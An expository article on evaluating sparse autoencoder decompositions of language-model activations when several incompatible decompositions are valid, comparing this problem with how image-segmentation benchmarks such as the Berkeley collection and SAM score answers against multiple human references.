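# Scoring interpretability methods when several incompatible decompositions are equally valid

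## How can two decompositions conflict and both be valid?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Much of the field involves breaking the numbers a network computes on the way to its output into parts that a person can understand one at a time. Such a breakdown is a decomposition, and so is a division of a photograph into regions or a collection of texts into groups. To check whether a method produces good decompositions, researchers score its parts by comparing them with a reference, which is a list of concepts, known features or human judgements that stands in for the right answer.

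There is often more than one reasonable way to decompose the same material. Two careful people may choose different levels of detail, or divide it along different lines altogether. A score based on one person's decomposition penalises a method for finding the other's, but a score that accepted any decomposition would measure nothing. Researchers in image segmentation, the part of computer vision that divides pictures into regions, were dealing with this problem by 2001. Interpretability researchers now face a version that is harder in some respects.

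### From activations to dictionaries

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a fragment of one). In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers still study, the activation has 768 entries. A single entry, or neuron, rarely has one clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper suggests that this happens because of superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons.

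A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rebuilds each activation x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and each weight f depends on the input. Each term in the sum belongs to one latent, a unit that is active when its weight is above zero. Training favours accurate reconstruction and penalises having many latents active at once. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The smallest had 768 latents and the largest 98,304, yet each had only about 35 to 44 active on average.

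Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside the model and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. It helps to use "latent" for a component of the autoencoder, "feature" for a property of the input that the network itself represents, and "concept" for a property that people have named and labelled. These need not match. When Bricken and colleagues went from a dictionary of 512 latents to one of 4,096, three latents replaced a single latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). One responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ordinary text. Hardly anyone would have listed that last property as a concept beforehand. The replacement of one latent by several narrower ones is called feature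 splitting.

### A hundred texts, divided three ways

Take 100 texts, 60 of them about mathematics, and treat each text as a single input. The mathematics texts differ in topic and in language:

| | English | French | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Geometry | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Analysis | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 36 | 24 | 60 |

Three hypothetical dictionaries divide mathematics differently. Coarse has one mathematics latent, active on all 60 texts. Topic has three latents, one each for algebra, geometry and analysis. Language has two, one for English mathematics and one for French mathematics. None of these latents is active on the other 40 texts.

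Topic and Language are both refinements of Coarse, because every group in either one lies inside a group in Coarse. They differ from Coarse only in level of detail, so merging groups within either one recovers Coarse.

In mutual refinement, each dictionary is finer than the other in some places. Suppose one dictionary separates English algebra from French algebra but groups geometry with analysis, while another keeps algebra whole and separates geometry from analysis. Neither refines the other overall, but for any single text, one dictionary's group containing that text lies inside the other's.

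Topic and Language cross because the algebra group and the English group overlap but neither contains the other. They share 18 texts, but 12 algebra texts are in French and 18 English texts are on other topics. Merging one dictionary's groups therefore can't produce the other's. Splitting the texts by both topic and language gives the six cells of the table, but neither dictionary has a group for "English algebra".

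Trained dictionaries show both patterns, though less neatly. In the smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one latent responded to "the" in mathematical prose and raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". A dictionary of 16,384 latents had narrower relatives of it, including one for machine learning, one for abstract algebra and topology, and one for gravitation and field theory. That resembles the step from Coarse to Topic, but Bricken and colleagues warn that the structure is "more complex than a tree", since latents both split and merge between one dictionary size and the next. Deng, Wan and colleagues found a division by language when they ran the same sentences in ten languages through three models: some latents were much more active on one language than on the rest (*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*,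 2025). Their French latents respond to French in general, so the imaginary latent for French mathematics is a simplification. They also set English aside after their first analysis because it often behaves differently from other languages in these models.

### Scoring latents against a reference

A feature-recovery metric pairs latents with items in a reference, measures how well each pair agrees, and returns a number, usually an average. The matching rule determines which pairs are allowed and how many.

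Some metrics compare learned directions with the true ones. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses two scores from that benchmark. One pairs latents with known directions one to one and averages their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The other pairs each latent with its best-correlated feature and measures how well the two match in when they are active.

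We can measure whether latents are active when they should be using only labels, without knowing the correct directions. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied a model that had learned chess from lists of moves. Their reference included 768 statements such as "there is a knight on F3", one for each kind of piece on each square. For each statement, they found the latent that detected it best, then averaged the scores.

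Suppose a faulty geometry latent is active on 16 of the 100 texts. Twelve are among the 20 geometry texts and four are not about mathematics.

- Precision is the share of the latent's active cases that are correct: 12/16 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the geometry texts that the latent catches: 12/20 = 0.60.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.
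- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the texts that both sets share by the texts in either set: 12/(16 + 20 − 12) = 0.50.

For a single pair, F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two measures rank candidates in the same order, but IoU gives the lower score. Both treat a latent as on or off, although its activity varies in degree. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count any activity above zero as on. Karvonen and colleagues try cut-offs from zero to 90% of the latent's maximum and keep the best one.

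### What "valid" can mean

In one sense, two decompositions are equally valid if they reconstruct the data equally well. Suppose the activation for each mathematics text is the sum of a vector for mathematics, a vector for the topic and a vector for the language, and each latent adds one fixed vector. The Topic dictionary captures the topic but misses the difference between French and English, while the Language dictionary does the opposite. Every topic has the same 60:40 mix of English and French, so topic and language are independent. Topic's average error is then the variance of the language vectors, and Language's is the variance of the topic vectors. If those variances are equal, the two dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well. Coarse does worse because it has both errors. A dictionary with three topic latents and two language latents would have no error, but it would need two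 active latents per text instead of one.

Leask and colleagues give a toy example in which two dictionaries rebuild every coloured shape equally well. A network represents three colours and three shapes. One dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and uses two of them to rebuild a blue square. The other has nine latents, one for each combination, and uses only the "blue square" latent.

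Intervention is a stricter test because it requires the decomposition to predict what happens when someone changes the activation. If Topic is right, removing the algebra direction should damage the network's handling of algebra in both languages. If Language is right, removing the French direction should damage its handling of French mathematics on every topic. Both predictions can be true of the same network because they concern different changes, which is the main reason crossing decompositions need not contradict each other. They group texts differently, and a network may well use both groupings.

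Deng and colleagues found evidence for the language half. When they removed the two directions most specific to a language, the model's predictions worsened much more on text in that language than on text in others. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of test from functional substitution, in which researchers replace an activation with its full reconstruction and check that the network behaves as before. A dictionary can pass the substitution test even if no single latent has the role its label suggests.

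The third meaning is recognition: people who see what the parts contain agree that the division is sensible. Topic and Language both pass easily.

These standards often give conflicting results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied sentences in which GPT-2 Small must identify which of two named people receives something. One relevant property, the order of the two names, is binary. Their autoencoders spread it over ten or more latents, each active on a small and mostly separate batch of sentences with no clear common meaning. This result fails the recognition standard outright. Makelov and colleagues did not call it a failure of the autoencoders, because the binary property may not belong to the most economical description of the network's states. Overfitting did not fully explain the result,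 since the latents were more similar across random seeds and training sets than chance would predict.

Tests of reconstruction and intervention can also give different results. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents to represent the direction with the most variance at one site in a network. Disturbing that direction at tokens after the first had no effect on the network's behaviour. An autoencoder whose training took the network's output into account used two latents for the same direction. Human recognition is a lenient test. The survey also covers a study of the language model BERT in which annotators found patterns in the top examples for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences.

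Some researchers have hoped that one decomposition would be best by every measure. Leask and colleagues call such a set of units canonical, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further, and their experiments are evidence against the idea that autoencoders find one. Williams and colleagues question the hope itself. They see no reason to assume that networks differ from cells, whose activity biologists explain at several levels, from ion channels to whole organs, without treating one level as the real one.

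Some disagreements are still errors, and the score alone can't identify them. The faulty geometry latent scores 0.67 against the geometry texts. If its 16 texts are exactly those that refer to a diagram, it perfectly detects something missing from the reference. If the texts have nothing in common and removing the latent has no consistent effect, it is an error.

### The parallel with image segmentation

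Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001), in *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, asked people to divide photographs of natural scenes into pieces, each of which "represents a distinguished thing in the image". They left the number of pieces open but suggested between 2 and 20. Two people's counts for the same photograph could differ by a factor of ten.

Martin and colleagues concluded that there is "no unique segmentation of an image" for two reasons. First, people may see the same arrangement but stop at different levels of detail. In one session they illustrate, a user outlines two puppies together and then separates them. Someone who stopped after the first step would have produced a coarser segmentation without disagreeing about anything. Second, people may perceive the scene differently. Martin and colleagues decided not to penalise refinement, but they thought it fair to call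 segmentations inconsistent when they came from different perceptions. By that rule, Topic is consistent with Coarse but not with Language. Their collection also contained plain errors. For one image, a few segmentations were so degenerate that every other segmentation in the database counted as a refinement of them.

Scoring image segmentations resembles scoring interpretability methods, since in both cases one object can be sensibly divided in several ways. But unlike latents, segments cannot overlap. *Overlapping Visual Grouping Without Semantic Priors* (2026) notes that each annotation in BSDS500, a later 500-image version of the Berkeley collection, is a single set of mutually exclusive regions, so it leaves out overlapping groupings. It also does not list every shadow or reflection. In a language model, dozens of latents are active at once, and what they respond to can overlap. In six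 layers of one model, Deng and colleagues found that the second most French-specific latent was also among the two most Spanish-specific. A single dictionary can therefore hold all of Topic and all of Language, whereas a single segmentation cannot hold two crossing divisions of a photograph. Crossing groupings conflict when a dictionary has room for only one of them, or when the reference lists only one.

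The other difference is that the Berkeley annotators could see what they disagreed about in a photograph, but nobody can pick out the algebra by looking at 768 numbers. A concept list comes from people who know the subject matter, which is why Karvonen and colleagues concede that their metrics are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions". A concept on such a list may be barely present in the network. For the chess model, Shi and colleagues note that classifiers trained directly on the activations with labelled examples scored below 0.95 F1 on 6 of the 15 strategy concepts, and the dictionaries did worst on those same concepts.

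## How did segmentation benchmarks allow for finer and coarser human answers?

Martin and colleagues expected annotators to segment images at different levels of detail, and they designed both the Berkeley data collection and the scoring to allow for this. Their first scores ignored differences in detail, which made the scores easy to cheat. Later benchmarks on the same photographs penalize these differences, but they compare each algorithm's segmentation with several people's, so an algorithm can do well by agreeing with some of them.

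### Collecting the segmentations

Martin and colleagues picked 1,000 photographs of 481 by 321 pixels from the Corel image database, all of them natural scenes with at least one discernible object. They kept the instructions deliberately vague, suggesting a range for the number of pieces and asking for little else except that the pieces have "approximately equal importance". They wanted people to divide each scene in whatever way came naturally, so that differences between annotators would reflect how they saw the scene rather than how they interpreted the task.

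The first annotators were students in a graduate computer vision class who were told to work as naive observers. They used a program that let them split one segment into two at a time and move pixels between segments. The software more often assigned photographs that someone else had already segmented, assigned none to more than five people, and never assigned two photographs to exactly the same group. The published analysis covers the first 150 segmentations of 50 greyscale images by 10 people.

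Martin and colleagues base their scoring on the assumption that a person perceives a scene as a tree, in which the scene contains things and the things contain parts. People who perceive the same tree can segment the image to different depths, so the tenfold variation in segment counts is not evidence that they disagree.

### From one pixel to a whole image

Write R(S, p) for the segment that contains pixel p in segmentation S. The local refinement error is the share of that segment that lies outside the other segmentation's segment at the same pixel:

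E(S₁, S₂, p) = |R(S₁, p) ∖ R(S₂, p)| / |R(S₁, p)|

The vertical bars count pixels, and ∖ means "in the first set but not in the second". The error is zero when S₁'s segment lies wholly inside S₂'s. It is above zero when S₁ is the coarser of the two at that pixel, and swapping S₁ and S₂ then brings it back to zero. Martin and colleagues turn this into a score for an image of n pixels in two ways:

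GCE = (1/n) · min{ Σ E(S₁, S₂, p), Σ E(S₂, S₁, p) }

LCE = (1/n) · Σ min{ E(S₁, S₂, p), E(S₂, S₁, p) }

Global Consistency Error (GCE) adds up the errors in each direction and keeps the smaller total, so it is zero only if one segmentation is at least as fine as the other everywhere. Local Consistency Error (LCE) takes the smaller error at each pixel, so it can be zero even when each segmentation is finer in a different part of the image. LCE is therefore never larger than GCE.

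Suppose four people segment a 12-pixel picture that contains two puppies of four pixels each and four pixels of background. Ann makes the puppies one segment and the background another. Ben gives each puppy its own segment. Cal keeps the puppies together but splits the background in half. Dee makes the first puppy one segment and groups the second with the background.

- Ann and Ben differ by simple refinement, so both errors are zero.
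- Ben and Cal differ by mutual refinement. Half of Ben's background lies outside Cal's segment at each of four pixels, which adds up to 2. In the other direction, half of Cal's puppy segment lies outside Ben's at each of eight pixels, which adds up to 4. GCE is 2/12 = 0.17, and LCE is zero.
- Ann and Dee cross at the second puppy, which Ann groups with the first puppy and Dee with the background. GCE is 4/12 = 0.33 and LCE is 2/12 = 0.17.

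Ben's answer also refines Dee's, so it has zero error against both Ann's and Dee's answers, even though those two contradict each other. A sufficiently fine answer is consistent with every side of a disagreement, and neither measure can penalize it for that.

### The validation and the loophole

If the theory is right, two people's segmentations of the same photograph should have a low error, and segmentations of different photographs a high one. The mean GCE was 0.11 for same-image pairs and 0.39 for different-image pairs. The mean LCE was 0.07 and 0.30, respectively. A GCE threshold of 0.16 for separating same-image from different-image pairs misclassified 5.9% of them, and an LCE threshold of 0.12 misclassified the same percentage.

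This clear separation supports the claim that people mostly agree once detail is set aside. But the upper figures are surprisingly low. The average LCE between outlines of two unrelated photographs is only 0.30 on a scale that runs to 1. A large segment in one picture will contain small segments from another wherever they happen to lie, and LCE counts this chance overlap as agreement.

Martin and colleagues pointed out that two extreme segmentations get zero error whatever the photograph. One puts every pixel in its own segment, which refines any human answer. The other treats the whole image as a single segment, which any human answer refines. They concluded that the measures are meaningful only when the two segmentations being compared have about the same number of segments.

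They fixed this by telling the algorithm how many segments to produce. They tested Normalized Cuts, which treats an image as a network of pixels, with stronger links between similar ones, and cuts it into strongly connected parts. The algorithm normally stops automatically, so they changed it to accept a number of segments. If the human segmentations of a photograph had 4, 9 and 13 segments, they ran it once for each number, then compared each result with each human segmentation. Its mean GCE was 0.28 and its mean LCE was 0.22. These rose to 0.38 and 0.31 when it was compared with human segmentations of the wrong photographs, which stand in for random guessing. By either measure, Normalized Cuts got a little over a third of the way from random guessing to human agreement.

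Matching the counts gives the algorithm part of the answer, because the annotators had to judge how many things a photograph contains. It also still allows a useless segmentation to score well. Suppose an algorithm has to return 13 segments and makes 12 of them single pixels, with the rest of the photograph in the thirteenth. Every human segment then lies inside the large one except for a few pixels. On an image of 154,401 pixels, the GCE is below 0.0002, far better than any human pair's average. Normalized Cuts doesn't do this, so its result is informative, but matching the counts would no longer be an adequate safeguard once someone tuned an algorithm to the score.

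### Matching boundaries instead of segments

In 2005, Estrada and Jepson's *Quantitative Evaluation of a Novel Image Segmentation Algorithm* objected that neither consistency error penalizes over-segmentation (far too many segments) or under-segmentation (far too few). Martin had noticed the same problem and proposed comparing the boundaries between segments. Precision is the share of the algorithm's boundary pixels that match a human boundary, and recall is the share of human boundary pixels that the algorithm finds. Splitting an image into single-pixel segments gives low precision because most of the resulting boundary pixels match no human boundary, while treating the whole image as one segment gives zero recall because it has no boundaries.

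People do not trace an edge to the exact pixel, so the matching needs some tolerance. The Berkeley software allows a distance of 0.75% of the image's diagonal, about four pixels, and finds the closest one-to-one match between the two sets of boundary pixels. One-to-one matching was slow, and Estrada and Jepson doubted that it was appropriate. In *Benchmarking Image Segmentation Algorithms* (2009), they matched boundary pixels by proximity instead, which allows several pixels to share a partner when two versions of the same line differ slightly in length.

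Precision and recall bring back the problem that the consistency errors had removed, because an answer finer than the reference loses precision and a coarser one loses recall. A reasonable answer's score therefore depends on how the benchmark combines its annotators' drawings. In their earlier paper, Estrada and Jepson merged everyone's boundaries into one composite drawing. *Boundary Detection Benchmarking* (Hou, Yuille and Koch, 2013) describes the Berkeley benchmark's less obvious rule. For precision, a boundary pixel from the algorithm counts as correct if it matches any annotator's drawing. For recall, the benchmark compares the algorithm's output with each drawing separately and adds up what the algorithm missed.

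Suppose five people trace a 100-pixel outline around the two puppies, and one of them also draws a 20-pixel line between the puppies. One algorithm finds only the outline, and another finds both.

| Reference | Outline only | Outline and line |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator who drew only the outline | precision 1.00, recall 1.00 | precision 0.83, recall 1.00 |
| All boundaries merged into one drawing | precision 1.00, recall 0.83 | precision 1.00, recall 1.00 |
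| Berkeley rule | precision 1.00, recall 0.96 | precision 1.00, recall 1.00 |

Merging the drawings makes the most detailed annotators the standard, so a coarse answer that four out of five people gave looks incomplete. Under the Berkeley rule, the same answer misses only 20 of the 520 boundary pixels that the five people drew in total and gets an F1 score of 0.98, while the finer answer loses no points. The rule is a workable way to allow for detail, and unlike the consistency errors, it requires that at least one person drew the extra line.

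### Choosing the level of detail

Algorithms also have to choose a level of detail. *Contour Detection and Hierarchical Image Segmentation* (Arbelaez, Maire and colleagues, 2011) addresses this with a method that converts the output of any boundary detector into a tree of regions, which contains a series of segmentations from fine to coarse. The detector gives each possible boundary a strength, and the user sets a threshold. A low threshold keeps weak boundaries and gives many small regions, while a high one leaves a few large ones.

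The benchmark reports the best F1 score in two ways. Optimal dataset scale (ODS) uses one threshold for all images. Optimal image scale (OIS) uses the best threshold for each image:

ODS = maxₜ F1(t), with precision and recall computed over the whole data set

OIS = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxₜ F1ᵢ(t), summed over the N images

OIS has much the same purpose as matching segment counts. Martin and colleagues set the level of detail before the algorithm ran, while OIS sets it afterwards by choosing the threshold that best matches the human answers. Those answers aren't available for a new photograph, so OIS measures how well the detector could do if the level of detail were chosen perfectly.

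The gap between ODS and OIS can be large for reasons that have little to do with finding edges. In *From the Superderivative to a Relative-Gradient Edge Operator*, Garnung Menéndez (2026) tested a detector that adjusts changes in brightness for local brightness. One version had an ODS of 0.538 and an OIS of 0.643. Changing only how each map of edge strengths was rescaled before thresholding raised ODS to 0.617 but OIS only to 0.648. The new rescaling barely changed how the detector ranked edges within each image, but it made a given threshold more consistent across images.

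For regions, the usual score is segmentation covering. It takes each human segment G, finds the algorithm's segment P with the highest IoU, and averages the results with larger segments counting for more:

covering = Σ |G| · max IoU(G, P) / Σ |G|

Using Ann's two segments as the reference shows how differently this works from the consistency errors:

| Answer | GCE | LCE | Covering |
|---|---|---|---|
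| Ben: separates the puppies | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Cal: halves the background | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Dee: second puppy with background | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| One segment for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| One segment per pixel | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Covering treats refinement as an error and penalizes splitting a large segment more than splitting a small one. It correctly gives the single-pixel answer a low score. The single-segment answer still scores higher than Dee's, partly because Ann's reference is so coarse. It scores only 0.33 if Ben's three segments are the reference.

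The formula does not account for level of detail, so benchmarks have to allow for finer and coarser answers by using several annotators. If the reference contains both Ann's and Ben's segments, each of their answers scores 0.83. Neither can reach 1, because one segmentation cannot both join the puppies and separate them. *Overlapping Visual Grouping Without Semantic Priors* lets a method submit overlapping regions, so a single answer could include each puppy and the pair. But covering counts only the best match for each reference segment and ignores the remaining regions, so a method can improve its score by submitting more of them. The paper reports the number of regions alongside the score.

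### Lines that only one person drew

Hou and colleagues examined the 300-image edition of the Berkeley collection, for which 28 people had drawn 1,667 boundary maps. They measured the strength of each piece of boundary by the share of annotators who had drawn it. About 29% of the labels were "orphans", drawn by only one person (the paper also gives 31%). Another 29% were "consensus" labels, drawn by every annotator of the image.

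To test whether the orphans were reliable, Hou and colleagues collected false alarms from eight algorithms, which are pieces of boundary that the benchmark had marked as wrong. Five people saw each false alarm next to an orphan from the same photograph and chose the stronger boundary. The majority chose the false alarm 50% of the time. Hou and colleagues then reset each algorithm's threshold for the stricter reference and repeated the test with consensus labels instead of orphans. This time, the majority chose the false alarm 11% of the time.

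Hou and colleagues concluded that benchmarks should exclude orphans, the boundaries only one person drew, especially under the Berkeley rule, which gives them so much influence. In the puppy example, one person's dividing line raises the finer algorithm's precision from 0.83 to 1.00, because 20 pixels that would otherwise be false alarms count as correct. Missing the line lowers recall only slightly, since only one drawing contains it. An algorithm therefore scores best by proposing many weak boundaries in case somebody drew them. When Hou and colleagues removed the weaker labels, average precision fell by 28.7% and recall by only 9%.

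The experiment is good evidence that the reference is incomplete, but weaker evidence that the orphans are mistakes. The participants judged which boundary was stronger, and a real line between two parts of one object will usually be weaker than the object's outline. Hou and colleagues accept that each human line seems to follow an actual edge, but they worry about equally good edges that nobody drew. Keeping only the consensus labels would not add those missing edges, and it would count every legitimate finer division as an error, which would return the algorithm that separates the puppies to a precision of 0.83.

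They also compared F1 on the consensus labels with F1 on a random selection of human boundaries of the same total length, and most algorithms scored no better on the consensus labels. How strongly a detector responded to a boundary was only weakly related to how many people had drawn it. Raising the threshold on those detectors removed boundaries but did not reliably keep the ones people consider most important, so choosing the best threshold is a poor substitute for choosing a level of detail as a person would.

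The official protocol did not change in response. The 200 images added to create BSDS500 have about the same proportion of orphans, 31%, and in October 2026 Garnung Menéndez was still using all the human drawings of each image. *Binarization-Aware Adjuster for Discrete Decision Learning with an Application to Edge Detection* (2025) describes two new references made by other researchers. UDED is a smaller collection that prioritizes consistent annotation, and BRIND labels the edges in BSDS500 by type, such as a shadow or a change in depth. BRIND is relevant to crossing decompositions because it records what kind of division a line belongs to, not only how many people drew it. The same paper still lists noisy and inconsistent annotation as a key bottleneck.

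### Which measures are still in use

The boundary scores have lasted best. Garnung Menéndez reports ODS, OIS and average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. *GTPBD-MM* (2026) applies ODS and OIS beyond the Berkeley photographs, to a new data set of terraced farmland. Region covering is also still in use, and *Overlapping Visual Grouping Without Semantic Priors* applied it to BSDS500 in September 2026. To tune the methods it compared, that paper also used two scores for whole segmentations, the probabilistic Rand index and variation of information. For boundaries, it merged all the annotators' drawings into one, as Estrada and Jepson had done, so its boundary recall penalises coarse answers more than the official benchmark's does.

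GCE and LCE seem to have largely dropped out of use. Neither of the two 2026 papers that test methods on BSDS500 relies on them.

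## How is one answer scored against several human references?

The rule for combining scores against several people's outlines can decide which algorithm ranks higher. Suppose three people outline the same object, and one algorithm's mask (the set of pixels it assigns to the object) has IoUs of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 with their outlines. Its mean score is 0.53 and its best match is 0.9. A second algorithm's mask has an IoU of 0.55 with each outline, so it ranks slightly higher by the mean but much lower by the best match.

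Which result is fairer depends on why the people differ. If all three were tracing the same edge with different amounts of error, the second mask may well be closer to the truth. But if one outlined a shirt and another outlined the person wearing it, the second mask may not correspond to anything in the picture.

### Averaging over annotators

The probabilistic Rand index looks at pairs of pixels instead of outlines. For each pair, p is the share of annotators who put both pixels in the same segment, and c is 1 if the algorithm does so and 0 if it does not. Peng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Segmentation Quality via Adaptive Composition of Reference Segmentations*, define the index for an answer S as an average over all M pairs of pixels:

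PRI(S) = (1/M) · Σ [ c·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p) ]

On each pair, the algorithm earns the share of annotators who made the same choice. The index runs from 0 to 1.

In the 12-pixel picture of two puppies, Ann joined the puppies, Ben kept all three parts separate, and Dee grouped the second puppy with the background. The picture has 66 pairs of pixels. All three people agree on 34 pairs and split two to one on the other 32. The pairs they agree on are those inside one puppy or inside the background, and those that link the first puppy to the background. Ben scores 0.84 because he is in the majority every time, while Ann and Dee each score 0.76. If Ben had also cut the first puppy in half, which nobody did, his score would have fallen to 0.78. Peng and colleagues observe that the index allows extra detail only where the annotators disagreed. This makes it stricter than the Berkeley consistency errors,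 which allow it everywhere.

If Eve, who groups the first puppy with the background, replaces Ben, each of the three people joins a different two parts of the picture, so a majority keeps any two parts separate. Ben's three-segment answer, which none of the three gave, scores highest at 0.76, and their own answers score 0.68 each.

A poor segmentation can also score high on the index. If a photograph has 20 segments of equal size, about 95% of its pixel pairs lie in different segments, so an algorithm that makes every pixel its own segment scores about 0.95. A normalised version of the index sets the expected score to zero, which lets researchers compare scores across images.

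### Accepting the best-matching reference

The alternative to averaging is to compare the answer with each reference and keep the highest score. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) did this in *SAM 3* for a model that takes a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines every matching object in an image. Many phrases have more than one reasonable reading. A "mouse" may be an animal or a device, a "mirror" may or may not include its frame, and people disagree about what counts as "large". For the main part of their benchmark, three people therefore annotated each phrase-image pair independently.

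For one image, the benchmark pairs the model's masks with a reference's masks one to one and counts a pair as correct if its IoU passes a threshold. This gives an F1 score against each annotator, and the rule keeps the best:

score(S) = max { F1(S, Y₁), F1(S, Y₂), F1(S, Y₃) }

Here S is the model's set of masks and each Y is one annotator's set. The benchmark pools the results over all images that contain the object, averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and multiplies the result by a measure of how reliably the model recognises whether the object is present. Out of a maximum of 100, SAM 3 scored 54.1, the strongest earlier system scored 24.6, and people scored an estimated 72.8.

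That human figure depends heavily on how one compares people with each other. Under what Carion and colleagues call the "oracle" protocol, they took the two annotators who agreed best on each image and phrase, and treated one as the prediction and the other as the reference. Under the "random pair" protocol, they drew two of the three annotators at random, repeated the draw a thousand times and reported the median. On the images with three annotations, people scored as follows:

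| | Best pair ("oracle") | Random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 76.2 | 55.5 |
| Outlining the objects (maximum 100) | 77.0 | 63.4 |
| Recognising whether they are present (maximum 1) | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The same people therefore score more than 20 points lower when the reference isn't chosen to suit their answers. In video, the overall score also fell, from 85.1 to 75.9 on one collection and from 73.5 to 53.4 on footage from smart glasses.

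The overall scores in the table are not directly comparable with 54.1 and 72.8, because the full benchmark adds many phrases for absent objects, each with only one annotation. Those phrases affect only the recognition part, so the outlining scores are still comparable. SAM 3's outlining score of 66.1 should be compared with 77.0, because SAM 3 was scored against the best match among three references. The random pairs' 63.4 involved no such choice, so comparing SAM 3 with it would make the model seem better than people at outlining objects.

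Even 77.0 overstates what a typical person would score, because it comes from the two annotators who agree most on each image. If one of the three makes a careless mistake, the other two become the best pair and the mistake doesn't affect the human score. The model's mistakes still count against it, so it is held to a harder standard than matching one competent annotator.

Best-match scoring rewards an algorithm for committing to one reading and carrying it out well, but only if one of the human references uses that reading. A single careless reference can also make a poor answer count as correct, much as one person's stray line could under the Berkeley precision rule.

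### Accepting the best of several predictions

The original Segment Anything Model (SAM), SAM 3's predecessor, did the opposite, comparing several predictions with one reference. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, built it to outline an object from a single click. A click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person. When the model could return only one mask, it averaged the valid ones, so they had it return three, which is usually enough for a whole object, a part and a part of that part. During training, only the mask with the smallest error counted toward the loss, so the other two could represent different readings. The model also ranks the masks by its estimate of each one's IoU.

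Mintun and colleagues compared SAM with RITM, the strongest earlier method for this task, on 23 data sets. When they scored only SAM's top-ranked mask, SAM won on 16 data sets. When they compared all three masks with the reference and kept the best, it won on all 23:

score(S₁, S₂, S₃) = max { IoU(S₁, Y), IoU(S₂, Y), IoU(S₃, Y) }

RITM returned one mask and SAM returned three, so some of that improvement would come from the extra attempts alone. But a separate experiment supports the view that the automatic scores understated SAM's quality. People rated masks from 1 to 10 without matching them to a reference. They consistently rated SAM's masks well above RITM's, including on two data sets where SAM had the lower automatic score. A version of SAM with only one output got lower ratings than the full model but still beat RITM, so the three outputs do not explain the whole advantage.

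The arithmetic is the same as in best-match scoring against several references, but the result means something different. Suppose an algorithm returns three masks with IoUs of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 with a single reference. The best-of-three score is again 0.9, but two of the masks match the reference poorly, and in ordinary use somebody has to pick out the good one without a reference. The drop in score from SAM's best mask to its top-ranked mask measures how often the model ranked another mask above a suitable one.

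The two kinds of scoring also differ in who chooses the number of options. The benchmark's designers choose how many references to collect, but the method's designers choose how many predictions to submit, and an extra prediction can never lower a best-of-several score. When a metric searches all of a sparse autoencoder's tens of thousands of latents for the one that best fits each concept, the autoencoder is scored like SAM rather than SAM 3.

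A set of references can also omit sensible answers. On BSDS500, Mintun and colleagues turned SAM's masks into edges and found that it drew sensible edges that no annotator had drawn. At 50% precision, its recall was 0.928, slightly above the 0.923 of HED, an edge detector trained on that collection. Its ODS, which also penalizes the extra edges, was 0.768, below HED's 0.788. Neither averaging nor best-match scoring can credit a division that is absent from every reference.

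### Composing a reference from several people's drawings

An answer can agree with one person about the left half of a photograph and with another about the right half. An algorithm that separates the puppies, as Ben did, and halves the background, as Cal did in the same example, matches neither person's answer, although each of its choices has human support. Peng and colleagues wanted to give full credit in such cases. For each answer, they build a new reference by choosing, at every pixel, which annotator's drawing to copy. The choice minimises

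E = Σ D(j) + λ · Σ u(j, k)

D(j) is the distance at pixel j between the answer and the chosen drawing. The second sum covers neighbouring pixels j and k copied from different people, and u is the penalty for switching between them, which is low where the annotators agree. The constant λ weights this penalty. With a small λ, the reference takes each pixel from whichever drawing is closest to the answer there. With a large λ, the whole reference comes from one person, so composition reduces to best-match scoring.

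Peng and colleagues compute the distances with filters that respond to the pattern of lines around a pixel, so a slightly displaced line costs little. The final score is an average over the N pixels:

Q = (1/N) · Σ (1 − 2·d(j)) · R(j)

Here d(j) is the distance between the answer and the composed reference. R(j) is the confidence in the copied piece, which is 1 if all annotators agree with it and falls as they diverge. Q runs from −1 to 1, and contested places count for less whether the answer is right or wrong there. In one example, two human segmentations scored 0.81 and 0.80 against references composed from three other people's segmentations. Averaging over the three gave 0.73 and 0.69.

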